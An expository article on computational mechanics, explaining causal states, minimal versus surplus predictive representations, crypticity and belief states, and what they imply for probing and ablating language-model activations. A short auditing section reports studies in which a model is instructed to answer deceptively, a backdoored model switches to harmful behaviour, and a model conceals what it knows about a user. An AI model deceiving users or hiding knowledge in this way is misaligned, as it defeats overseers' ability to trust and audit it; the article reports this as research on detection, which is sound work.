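# Optimal versus minimal representations: why a predictive model can store more about the past than prediction needs

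## Background: predicting a sequence from a summary of its past

A predictive model of a sequence uses what has come so far to give probabilities for what comes next. Weather forecasting works this way, and so do large language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The past is usually long, and much of it doesn't help predict the future, so a model can often use a summary of it instead. A summary is optimal if no other gives better predictions. It is minimal if it is optimal and contains nothing that prediction doesn't need.

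Suppose that tomorrow's weather in a town depends only on today's. A forecaster then needs to know only today's weather. If she also keeps a diary of the weather over the past thirty years, her forecasts stay the same, so someone who saw only the forecasts could not tell whether the diary existed. Her records are optimal, because they let her forecast as well as possible, but not minimal, because they contain more than she needs. Neural networks trained to predict text may also store more about the past than they need. Training scores their predictions, and it is not obvious that anything in training makes them discard the extra information.

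### Entropy and mutual information

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, start with a stochastic process, which is a sequence of random variables $\dots, X_{-1}, X_0, X_1, \dots$, each taking a value from a countable alphabet, with a definite probability for every finite stretch of values. They assume the process is stationary, so these probabilities do not change over time. At any moment, the past is everything observed so far and the future is everything that follows. For a language model, the values are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the past is the tokens up to the current position. Real text has a beginning and is hardly stationary, so the theory is an idealisation when applied to language models.

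Now give the town some numbers. Each day is wet or dry and repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, which over the years makes half the days wet. The *entropy* of a random variable,

$$H[X] = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x),$$

measures the uncertainty about it in bits, roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to pin the value down. With no record to go on, tomorrow's weather has an entropy of 1 bit. The *conditional entropy* $H[X|Y] = H[X,Y] - H[Y]$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. For someone who knows today's weather, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about tomorrow remain. The *mutual information* $I[X;Y] = H[X] - H[X|Y]$ is the reduction that $Y$ brings, here 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

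A diary of the last seven days, including today, has an entropy of about 3.81 bits. The first day contributes 1 bit, and each of the next six contributes 0.47. The diary's mutual information with tomorrow's weather is still 0.53 bits. For someone who already has today's entry, the other six entries add 2.81 bits of surplus information, which describes the past but doesn't improve predictions of the future.

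### Sufficient and minimal summaries

A statistic is any function of the data. Haslinger, Klinkner and Shalizi (2009), in *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains*, a study of recordings from neurons, call a statistic $\eta$ of $X$ sufficient for predicting $Y$ when

$$I[\eta(X);Y] = I[X;Y].$$

The summary then contains as much information about $Y$ as the full data does. Equivalently, once $\eta(X)$ is known, also seeing $X$ does not help predict $Y$. The definition depends only on the true joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, not on a model of them.

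The whole past is a sufficient statistic of itself, and Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no summary can leave less uncertainty about the future than the whole past does. But they find keeping all of it "rather bulky and uncomfortable", which motivates the second definition. A sufficient statistic $\epsilon$ is *minimal* if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic: for each sufficient $\eta$ there is a function $h$ with $\epsilon(X) = h(\eta(X))$. In the town, today's entry is the minimal statistic, and anyone with the diary can look it up. The diary is sufficient but not minimal, because nobody can reconstruct it from today's entry.

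Haslinger and colleagues note that a minimal sufficient statistic always exists and is essentially unique. For a process, this statistic groups together pasts that give the same probabilities for the entire future. These groups are called causal states. Paul Riechers, a physicist who co-founded the research organisation Simplex, stated the rule in an interview with Filan, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*: "don't distinguish pasts that don't distinguish themselves for the purpose of prediction". An optimal predictor must distinguish pasts that give different probabilities for the future, but it can break this rule by also distinguishing pasts that give the same probabilities.

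### What next-token training measures

Developers train a language model by showing it text and scoring the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The score is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(X_{t+1}\mid X_{1:t})\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the average runs over positions in the training text. The text contains actual next tokens, never their true probabilities, so the method works by making the observed data as probable as possible. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, illustrates this principle, maximum likelihood, with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses: the probability of heads that makes such a result likeliest is 0.85.

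The loss splits into two parts. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the identity as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_\theta) + H(P),$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of the text, $Q_\theta$ is the model's, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two differ and is zero only when they agree. The entropy $H(P)$ is a floor that no model can get under; *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) calls it the irreducible loss. In the town the floor is 0.47 bits a day. A forecaster who always announces even odds pays 1 bit, and one who is overconfident and gives 0.99 to a repeat of today's weather pays 0.68.

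The forecaster with the diary has a loss of 0.47 bits, the same as she would have without it. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, and a network can produce the right probabilities from an internal summary that stores only what prediction needs or from one that stores more. If training does make networks discard surplus information, the cause must be something other than this formula, such as limited width, the way the optimiser searches, or an extra term in the loss.

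### Transformers and recurrent networks

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. At the start this vector encodes only the token at that position, and the model's layers then revise it one after another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, write the revision at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

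$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it and adds to it. Because the update is a sum, what an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer happens to write something that cancels it. After the last layer, a final map turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

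The MLP works on one position at a time, while *attention* moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes a query, compares it with a key from every position available to it, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to add in a mix of vectors from those positions. In a language model, the available positions are the current one and all earlier ones. So if a letter gives a name in its first line and the name matters again fifty words later, the model can retrieve it from the first line.

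A recurrent network cannot look back at earlier tokens. It reads the text one token at a time and keeps a single state, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$, so it can use a name it read fifty tokens ago only if the state has retained that name through all fifty updates. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) argues that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state, because their memory grows with the text and attention can look up any part of it. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) starts from the same premise.

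Attention loosens the constraint in two ways. The vectors at all positions together can hold far more than prediction needs, while the vector at any single position can hold less than a sufficient statistic of the past, because whatever it lacks is still available at earlier positions. Teoh and colleagues point out that even if a transformer predicts the next token perfectly, its final vector at a position may not suffice for predicting the rest of the sequence. In a recurrent network, perfect next-token prediction does guarantee that the state suffices. Haslinger and colleagues cite a theorem that a statistic is sufficient for the whole future if it is sufficient for the next step and can be updated from its own previous value and the new symbol. A recurrent state meets the second condition by construction.

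Neither architecture guarantees a minimal representation. A recurrent state has a fixed size, but a vector of a thousand numbers can still store much about the past that prediction doesn't need.

### Present, readable and used

Researchers most often fit a *linear probe* to find out what a network's internal vectors (its activations) contain. They record the activations at one point in the network on many inputs, label each input with a property, such as whether a sentence is true, and fit a linear map from the activations to the label. If the map predicts the label well on new inputs, the property is linearly readable there.

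"The model represents this property" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the information is *present*, meaning that the activations have some mutual information with the property, even if only through a difference in the tenth decimal place. A stronger claim is that the information is *easy to read out*, meaning that a simple decoder recovers it. Suppose two activations hold independent random bits. The pair fully determines whether the bits differ, yet the best linear classifier gets only three of the four combinations right. So a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. A very flexible probe can overstate what the model represents, because it may compute the property itself or fit noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on randomly assigned labels.

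The third claim is that the model *uses* the information, meaning its predictions would change if the information changed. A probe alone cannot establish this. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use.

The usual test for use is *ablation*. The experimenter removes the information from the activations, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the predictions. If the probe reads along a direction $w$, the simplest removal subtracts the activation's component along it:

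$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-coordinate example to show how easy it is to ablate what a probe reads without removing the information. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a newly fitted probe can read $y$ from the second copy just as accurately. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers rely on the first copy and doesn't change if they rely on the second. In both cases the representation still contains $y$, so the experimenter has not learned how the model performs without it.

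Jiang observed both patterns. In transformers he trained to track the nesting depth of brackets, deleting the probe's direction removed close to a third of the task accuracy, yet a refitted probe still scored 1.000. He also tested a pretrained Mamba model, a recurrent-style alternative to the transformer, on tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its accuracy fell by 0.02% when he deleted one direction, but it lost almost all its accuracy when he deleted directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Repeated deletion, with the deletion of equally many random directions as a control, is the better test, though it still removes only what a linear probe can find. A model that still performs well after an ablation may have a second way to compute the same answer, so even a careful ablation gives better evidence that a model uses the deleted information than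 that it doesn't.

### Why interpreters and auditors care

When a trained network stores more than the minimal statistic, a probe can succeed by finding information that doesn't matter to prediction. This couldn't happen if the network kept only the minimal statistic, because any two pasts the probe could tell apart would then have different futures.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that align with a truth probe to the features that affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, factual statements to judge true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. They identified features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's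 answer responded to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features are better described as weakly used than as unused.

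A probe is often useful to auditors, who check models for hidden knowledge or behaviour, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detects when a deliberately backdoored model is about to switch to its harmful behaviour, separating triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to acknowledge that it had information about the user's gender, but methods that read its activations found a strong signal of that gender during the refusal.

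This openness is also a privacy risk. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models one-word questions about a single object in a picture. They could recover the colours and number of the other objects from the residual stream.

Surplus information can also mislead the auditor. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and on tests with secret-keeping models it outperformed earlier methods that look inside the network. But Barez and colleagues warn that such a system may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and reason from that, in which case the auditor learns little about what the model was doing with the prompt.

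## Proofs about the minimal predictor and its equally accurate rivals

The Golden Mean process is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never appear in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0, it is always 1. Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, trace the name to the number of permitted sequences, which grows with each added symbol by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. The process is simple enough that every quantity in Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs can be worked out by hand. Those proofs establish what an optimal predictor must store and what else it may store.

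### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

Write $\overleftarrow{x}$ for a particular past and $\overrightarrow{X}$ for the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield treat two pasts as equivalent when they give every possible future the same probability:

$$\overleftarrow{x}\sim\overleftarrow{x}' \iff P(\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{x}').$$

This relation divides the set of all pasts into groups called causal states, with each past in exactly one group. The function $\epsilon$ maps each past to its causal state, and $S=\epsilon(\overleftarrow{X})$ is the process's current causal state. One can picture sorting the pasts into groups by the probabilities they give for the next symbol, then splitting those groups by the probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the limit of this sorting. There may be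 finitely many, countably infinitely many, or a continuum of them.

Shalizi and Crutchfield use the word "causal" in a deliberately weak sense, to mean that one kind of event regularly follows another, with probabilities in place of certainties. The probabilities of the observed sequences determine the causal states, so finding them doesn't require intervening on the system.

For the Golden Mean process the sorting finishes at the first step. All pasts that end in 1 give the same future, and so do all pasts that end in 0. Call these causal states A and B. The process enters B only from A, and does so half the time it is in A, so B is half as probable as A. The probabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the statistical complexity, which is the entropy of the causal states, is

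$$C = H[S] = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. Two equivalent pasts give every future the same probability, including the symbol $x$ and the longer future "$x$, then $f$". The probability of $f$ once $x$ has occurred is the second of these probabilities divided by the first, so it is also the same for both pasts. The two pasts therefore remain equivalent when $x$ follows both. The causal states and their transition probabilities make up the *epsilon-machine*. In the Golden Mean case it has three transitions: a 1 keeps the process in A, a 0 moves it from A to B, and a 1 moves it from B back to A. A forecaster who tracks the causal state can discard each symbol after using it to update the state.

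States A and B don't cover every past that has a beginning. Before the first symbol, the chance of a 1 is 2/3, which matches neither state. Shalizi and Crutchfield call such start-up conditions transient causal states and set them aside because their theorems concern infinitely long pasts. A language model's input always has a beginning, so the model has to distinguish some of these extra states at early positions.

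### Why the causal state predicts as well as the whole past

Theorem 1 compares the causal state with an arbitrary summary $R=\eta(\overleftarrow{X})$. For every summary and for every number $L$ of future symbols,

$$H[\overrightarrow{X}^L\mid R]\;\ge\; H[\overrightarrow{X}^L\mid \overleftarrow{X}]\;=\;H[\overrightarrow{X}^L\mid S].$$

The inequality holds because $R$ is a function of the past, so it cannot be more informative about the future than the past itself. The equality holds by construction. Every past in a causal state gives the same probabilities for the future, so the state gives those probabilities too, and the entropy depends only on them. The causal state is therefore a sufficient statistic.

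In the Golden Mean process, the next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty in state A and none in state B. The long-run average is 2/3 bit (about 0.667), which is the entropy rate $h$ of the process and therefore the lowest possible loss.

### Prescient rivals and the Refinement Lemma

Any function of the past groups together the pasts on which it takes the same value. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the collection of all such groupings "Occam's pool". A grouping is a *prescient rival* if, for every $L$, it leaves the same uncertainty about the next $L$ symbols as the causal states do. Prescient rivals are sufficient statistics, so they are the optimal representations that a network might learn instead of the causal states.

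Under the Refinement Lemma, each group of pasts in a prescient rival must lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts whose total probability is zero. A rival can still split a causal state into several groups.

The proof relies on the concavity of entropy. Suppose a rival's group contains pasts from several causal states, in proportions $\lambda_i$, and that these states give the future distributions $P_i$. Someone who knows only the group must forecast with the mixture of those distributions, and

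$$H\Big[\sum_i \lambda_i P_i\Big]\;\ge\;\sum_i \lambda_i H[P_i].$$

The two sides are equal only if all the distributions with nonzero weight in the mixture are the same. Different causal states have different distributions by definition, so for some $L$ the straddling group leaves more uncertainty than the causal states would. The rival is therefore not prescient.

Suppose a forecaster of the Golden Mean process remembers only the symbol before the last one. If that symbol was a 0, the last symbol must have been a 1, so she knows that the process is in A and forecasts correctly. If it was a 1, the process is equally likely to be in A or B, and her best forecast gives a 1 probability 3/4. That forecast has an entropy of 0.811 bits, whereas knowing the state would reduce the average to 0.5 bits. She is in this position two-thirds of the time, so her average loss is 0.874 bits per symbol, well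 above the minimum of 0.667. Her memory holds 0.918 bits, as much as the causal states hold, but it groups together pasts that require different forecasts.

The converse of the lemma also holds. If each group of a rival lies inside a single causal state, all the pasts in a group give the same distribution over futures, so forecasting from the group is as accurate as forecasting from the full past. A summary is therefore optimal exactly when it refines the causal states.

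Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that the argument can't be reversed to show that the causal states refine every rival. Merging two parts of the same causal state mixes identical distributions, which adds no uncertainty, so a rival can keep those parts separate and predict equally well. It loses accuracy only when it merges pasts that predict differently. Crutchfield and Shalizi give an earlier, plainer version of the proof in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, where they express the rival's refinement of the causal states by saying that every causal state is a union of the rival's states.

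### Minimality and uniqueness

Because each group of a prescient rival sits inside one causal state, anyone who knows the group can work out the causal state. There is a function $g$ with $S=g(R)$, up to events of probability zero. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so

$$C = H[S]=H[g(R)]\le H[R].$$

By Theorem 2, no optimal summary of the past has lower entropy than the causal states. The existence of $g$ also makes the causal states the minimal sufficient statistic.

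The theorem justifies speaking of *the* memory of a process. Crutchfield and Shalizi describe a machine with three hidden states arranged in a ring. At each step it either stays where it is and emits a 0 or moves to the next state and emits a 1, with equal probability. The output is a series of fair coin tosses, however many states the ring has. They call the enlarged versions "Rube Goldberg" automata, after the cartoonist who drew complicated devices for simple jobs. A ring of 1,024 states has a state entropy of 10 bits. But coin tosses have a single causal state, and therefore zero statistical complexity, because the past doesn't help predict the next toss.

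Theorem 3 adds that the minimum is unique. One can write the joint entropy of $R$ and $S$ in two ways:

$$H[R]+H[S\mid R]=H[S]+H[R\mid S].$$

The Refinement Lemma implies that $H[S\mid R] = 0$ for any prescient rival $R$. If the rival also has the same entropy as the causal states $S$, then $H[R\mid S] = 0$ too, so each determines the other and they differ only in their labels.

The minimal predictor is unique in which pasts it distinguishes, but it can encode them in different ways. Two networks could both be minimal predictors of the Golden Mean process while one encodes A and B as opposite vectors and the other uses two vectors with no obvious relation. The theorem guarantees that the causal state is present in any optimal representation, but the function $g$ may be very complicated, so a linear probe may not be able to read the state out. All three theorems assume that the model predicts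 the entire future and that it does so from a summary of the past. Relaxing either assumption can allow smaller models.

### Every refinement has the same loss

Any two refinements of the causal states give the same probabilities after every past, so both achieve the minimum loss, and their losses are equal on every sequence, not just on average. The causal states and the complete record of the past both achieve this minimum, and there are usually infinitely many summaries between them that do too. The loss alone therefore cannot distinguish the minimal predictor from the others. For example, a forecaster of the Golden Mean process could remember the last symbol along with either whether the number of 0s so far is odd or the symbol from fifty steps ago.

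Finding the causal states in the activations of a network trained to the lowest possible loss is no evidence that its representation is minimal. If those activations are everything the network predicts from, the Refinement Lemma already implies that the causal states are there, though not that a probe can find them. To test whether the representation is minimal, a researcher has to compare pasts inside one causal state. In the Golden Mean process, for example, pasts ending in 11 and pasts ending in 01 have the same distribution over futures, so she could check whether the activations still differ in a way that reveals the second-to-last symbol.

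Real networks don't predict exactly optimally, and the Refinement Lemma covers only predictors that do. A nearly optimal network might merge a few causal states and split others. Shalizi and Crutchfield expected a series of best machines, from one that remembers nothing up to the epsilon-machine, each the smallest for its level of accuracy. They called this the "prediction frontier" and left its shape as an open problem. Their proofs also assume exact knowledge of the process's probabilities, which a researcher has for a synthetic process like this one but not for English.

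### How much surplus a rival holds

The identity behind the uniqueness theorem also measures the surplus. For a sufficient statistic $R$, the term $H[S\mid R]$ is zero, which leaves

$$H[R\mid S]=H[R]-C.$$

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the representation once we know the causal state. This surplus information equals the representation's memory minus the minimum an optimal predictor needs.

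Suppose a forecaster of the Golden Mean process remembers the last two symbols. Only the pairs 11, 01 and 10 can occur, each with probability 1/3, so the forecaster stores $\log_2 3\approx1.585$ bits. The minimal predictor stores 0.918 bits, so the surplus is 0.667 bits. The pairs 11 and 01 both belong to state A and are equally likely there, so telling them apart takes 1 bit whenever the process is in A, which is two-thirds of the time. The pair 10 is the only one in state B, so it adds nothing to the surplus.

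This rival has appeared in practice in *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies*, which applies epsilon-machines to the stacking of layers in crystals. The paper shows a two-symbol reconstruction of the Golden Mean process and labels it "nonminimal".

Longer memories follow a simple rule. The entropy of a block of $k$ symbols, for this process, is

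$$H[X_{1:k}] = \mathbf{E}+kh,$$

where $\mathbf{E}\approx0.252$ bits is a constant of the process, discussed below, and $h=2/3$. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, a study of how block entropies grow, gives the same values. Each further symbol adds 2/3 bit to the memory and nothing to the forecasts, so remembering the last $k$ symbols gives a surplus of $(k-1)\times\tfrac{2}{3}$ bits.

| What the forecaster remembers | Memory $H[R]$ (bits) | $H[R\mid S]$ (bits) | Loss (bits per symbol) |
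|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| Only the symbol before last | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.874 |
| The last symbol (causal states) | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |
| The last two symbols | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| The last three symbols | 2.252 | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| The last ten symbols | 6.918 | 6.000 | 0.667 |

In a long memory, the surplus grows at the entropy rate, so it grows fastest when the process is most random. A sequence that repeats with a fixed period has an entropy rate of zero. Once a forecaster knows where she is in the cycle, she can work out all the earlier symbols, so remembering them adds no surplus.

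The difference $H[R]-C$ equals the surplus memory only when the representation is sufficient. In the second row of the table, the forecaster who remembers only the symbol before last has the same amount of memory as the causal states, so $H[R]-C$ is zero even though 0.667 bits of her memory have nothing to do with the causal state. She also lacks another 0.667 bits that she needs. If a network's loss is noticeably above the floor, one has to estimate $H[R\mid S]$ directly.

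A representation may also contain randomness of its own. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) defines *gauge information* as the uncertainty about a model's state that remains even when the entire past and future are known. For example, if the coin-tossing ring model starts at a random position, no record of the tosses reveals its position, so its state entropy exceeds the statistical complexity even though its state stores nothing about the past. A trained network's activations are normally a fixed function of the text it has read. In that case, there is no gauge information, and all of the surplus entropy is information about the past.

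### Why even the minimal predictor stores more than past and future share

One might expect a predictor with no surplus to store exactly the information that the past and the future have in common. This shared quantity is the *excess entropy*,

$$\mathbf{E}=I[\overleftarrow{X};\overrightarrow{X}].$$

For the Golden Mean process it equals the reduction in uncertainty about the next symbol that the last symbol brings, 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits. But the causal states hold 0.918 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that $\mathbf{E}$ can never exceed $C$ and warn against reading it as the amount of information a process stores. The difference later acquired a name, *crypticity*:

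$$\chi = C-\mathbf{E}=H[S\mid\overrightarrow{X}].$$

The right-hand expression is the uncertainty about the present causal state for someone who can see the whole future but none of the past. In the Golden Mean process, if the future begins with a 0, the present state must be A. If it begins with a 1, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols don't help because a 1 from either state leaves the process in A. The future begins with a 1 two-thirds of the time, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty, so the crypticity is 0.667 bits.

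A forecaster needs these bits because she must set her probabilities before the next symbol arrives. If the last symbol was a 0, she should be certain of a 1, and if it was a 1, she should give even odds. If the next symbol is a 1, the state before it no longer matters for later forecasts, and she can forget it. But if she had forgotten it one step earlier, her forecast of that symbol would have been worse. Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues (2011), in *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?*, describe crypticity as information that is necessary for current prediction and that the predictor must erase later.

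*Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (2009) makes the connection with erasure exact by proving that $C-\mathbf{E}$ equals the logical irreversibility of the epsilon-machine. A step is logically irreversible if different starting points lead to the same result, because the result then doesn't determine the starting point. The Golden Mean process loses its 0.667 bits because a 1 sends both A and B to A.

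Mahoney and colleagues argue that the extra information stored by a minimal optimal predictor is unavoidable, in reply to their own objection that such a predictor should not need more information than it uses. Many processes with high crypticity have much smaller generators, but an observer who predicts with such a generator must track mixtures of its states, and these mixtures are the causal states again.

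The gap between stored and shared information depends on the process. In the Even Process, 1s come only in unbroken runs of even length. When a new pair of 1s starts with probability 1/2, this process also has two causal states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy rate of 2/3 bit. The state indicates whether the current run of 1s is complete or halfway through a pair. One can recover it from the future by counting the 1s before the next 0, since an odd number means that the process is halfway through a pair. Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield therefore find a crypticity of zero, with all 0.918 bits of stored information shared between past and future. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) calls the Golden Mean process a "perfect complement" to the Even Process, since the two have the same amount of memory and the same randomness but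 differ in how much of that memory can be recovered from the future.

Only surplus can be forgotten without increasing a forecaster's loss, though crypticity is easy to mistake for it because both are information about the past that the future doesn't contain. In the Golden Mean process, the crypticity is 0.667 bits, and so is the surplus of a forecaster who remembers two symbols. Her loss stays at 0.667 if she stops distinguishing 11 from 01, but rises to 0.918 if she stops distinguishing A from B. Surplus separates pasts whose futures have identical probabilities, whereas crypticity arises when the futures have different probabilities but the same continuation can follow either state.

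Even a minimal predictor can share far more information with the past than with the future, so finding this pattern in a network's internal representation does not prove that the representation stores surplus information. The minimal predictor of the Golden Mean process, for example, shares 0.918 bits with the past and 0.252 bits with the future. Crutchfield and colleagues extend the definition of crypticity to any model, as the information its states share with the past but do not pass on to the future. The two-symbol forecaster has a crypticity of 1.333 bits, of which half is overhead that every optimal predictor carries and half is surplus. Separating the two requires knowing the causal states.

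An optimal predictor may have to store much more information than the past and future share. The forecaster in the weather town stores 1 bit, today's weather, although past and future share only 0.53 bits. If the probability of a repeat were 0.51 instead of 0.9, she would still need the full bit to forecast optimally, but the shared information would fall to about 0.0003 bits. More generally, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) explain in *Taxonomy of Prediction* that a process can look almost perfectly random and still contain very long-range correlations that improve prediction slightly, and that an optimal predictor has to store whatever it needs to exploit them. They add that for processes generated by hidden Markov models, the statistical complexity is typically infinite while the excess entropy is finite.

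So a very large memory can contain no surplus. In practice, though, it may be hard to tell needed information from surplus by looking at the loss. In the town where the weather repeats with probability 0.51, a forecaster who forgot today's weather would increase their average loss by only 0.0003 bits a day. If that probability were exactly 0.5, the two causal states would merge and the bit recording today's weather would be surplus.

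## What counts as minimal depends on the target, the generator and the resource

When we judge whether a record of today's weather is surplus in the weather town, we assume that the forecaster wants to predict the entire future, that she has only the past to go on, and that entropy is the right measure of memory. Changing any of these assumptions can change the minimum.

### Belief states and how to update them

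Researchers often describe a process by a machine that could generate it. In a *hidden Markov model*, the machine is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Zero-One-Random process, which repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Its machine has three states, S0, S1 and SR, named after what it emits next.

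An ideal observer knows how the machine works but not which state it is in. Her *belief state* is a list of probabilities for the hidden states, written as a row vector $\eta$. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ has in row $i$ and column $j$ the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, she multiplies her belief by this matrix and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

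$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule. The denominator is the probability that she gave to $x$ before it appeared. For the Zero-One-Random process, with the states in the order S0, S1, SR,

$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

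Before the first token, the observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. Either the machine was in S1 and is now in SR, or it was in SR and is now in S0. The multiplication gives (1/6, 0, 1/3), which sums to 1/2, so her new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, the same steps give (1/2, 1/2, 0). After the third token she knows the machine's state, because only S0 can now produce a 0 and only S1 can produce a 1.

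The belief states and the transitions between them form the *mixed-state presentation* ("mixed state" is an older name for a belief state). Many different pasts can lead to the same belief (*Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, 2025). The Zero-One-Random process has seven beliefs. Three identify the hidden state with certainty, and the other four occur only in the first few steps. *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (2020) calls beliefs like these four "transient" and beliefs that keep occurring "recurrent".

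### The next token and the entire future

Three of the seven beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it:

| Tokens seen | Belief over S0, S1, SR | Next token is 0 | Token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

This is called *next-token degeneracy*. Five categories are enough to predict only the next token, because these three beliefs can be merged into one, but predicting the entire future requires keeping all seven beliefs distinct.

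A token-by-token predictor is scored only on the next token at each step, but it will also have to predict later tokens. Suppose a recurrent predictor treats the openings 10 and 01 as the same because both leave the third token at even odds. This doesn't increase its loss on the third token. But if the third token is a 0, the fourth is certain to be a 1 after the opening 10 and a 0 after the opening 01, and the predictor no longer has the information to distinguish the openings. The two openings are equally likely, so its average loss on the fourth token after them is 0.906 bits, compared with 0.25 bits for a predictor that keeps them apart.

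A transformer can access the opening again, so the argument doesn't establish what it must store at each position. Shai and colleagues conjecture that an optimal transformer must still hold the whole belief at each position, but spread across its layers. The last layer can lose any distinction that doesn't affect the next token, because the model uses that layer only to compute next-token probabilities. The difference between the openings 10 and 01 can therefore be unnecessary in a transformer's final vector, even though a recurrent network's state must contain it.

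In the Zero-One-Random process, the degeneracy ends once the observer knows the hidden state, since S0, S1 and SR each give a different next-token distribution. It persists in some other processes, such as the Random-Random-XOR process, which Shai and colleagues also study. In that process, every third bit is 1 if the two random bits before it differ and 0 if they match. Even an observer who knows her exact position in the cycle gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the second bit, whatever the first bit was, but she must remember the first bit to predict the third.

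Information that is surplus for predicting the entire future is also surplus for predicting the next token, because the next token is part of that future. But information that is surplus for the next token may be needed to predict later ones, so a test that compares pasts with the same next-token prediction can misclassify necessary information as surplus.

### Belief states can hold more than prediction needs

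The belief state is not always the minimal representation, because a belief is about a particular machine and many machines can generate the same process. For example, a fair coin can be generated by a machine with two states, Heads and Tails. In either state, the machine emits heads or tails with equal probability and moves to the matching state, so its state records the last toss. After one toss, an observer knows the state for certain. Her belief is (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, so it holds 1 bit. The probabilities of future tosses are the same in both cases, so the process has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero. A network trained on coin tosses that represented this belief would store one bit more than prediction needs.

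The recorded coin is the weather town with the repeat probability set to 0.5. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) call the general case the perturbed coin in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*. The two causal states merge at 0.5, but the belief over the two-state machine still holds 1 bit.

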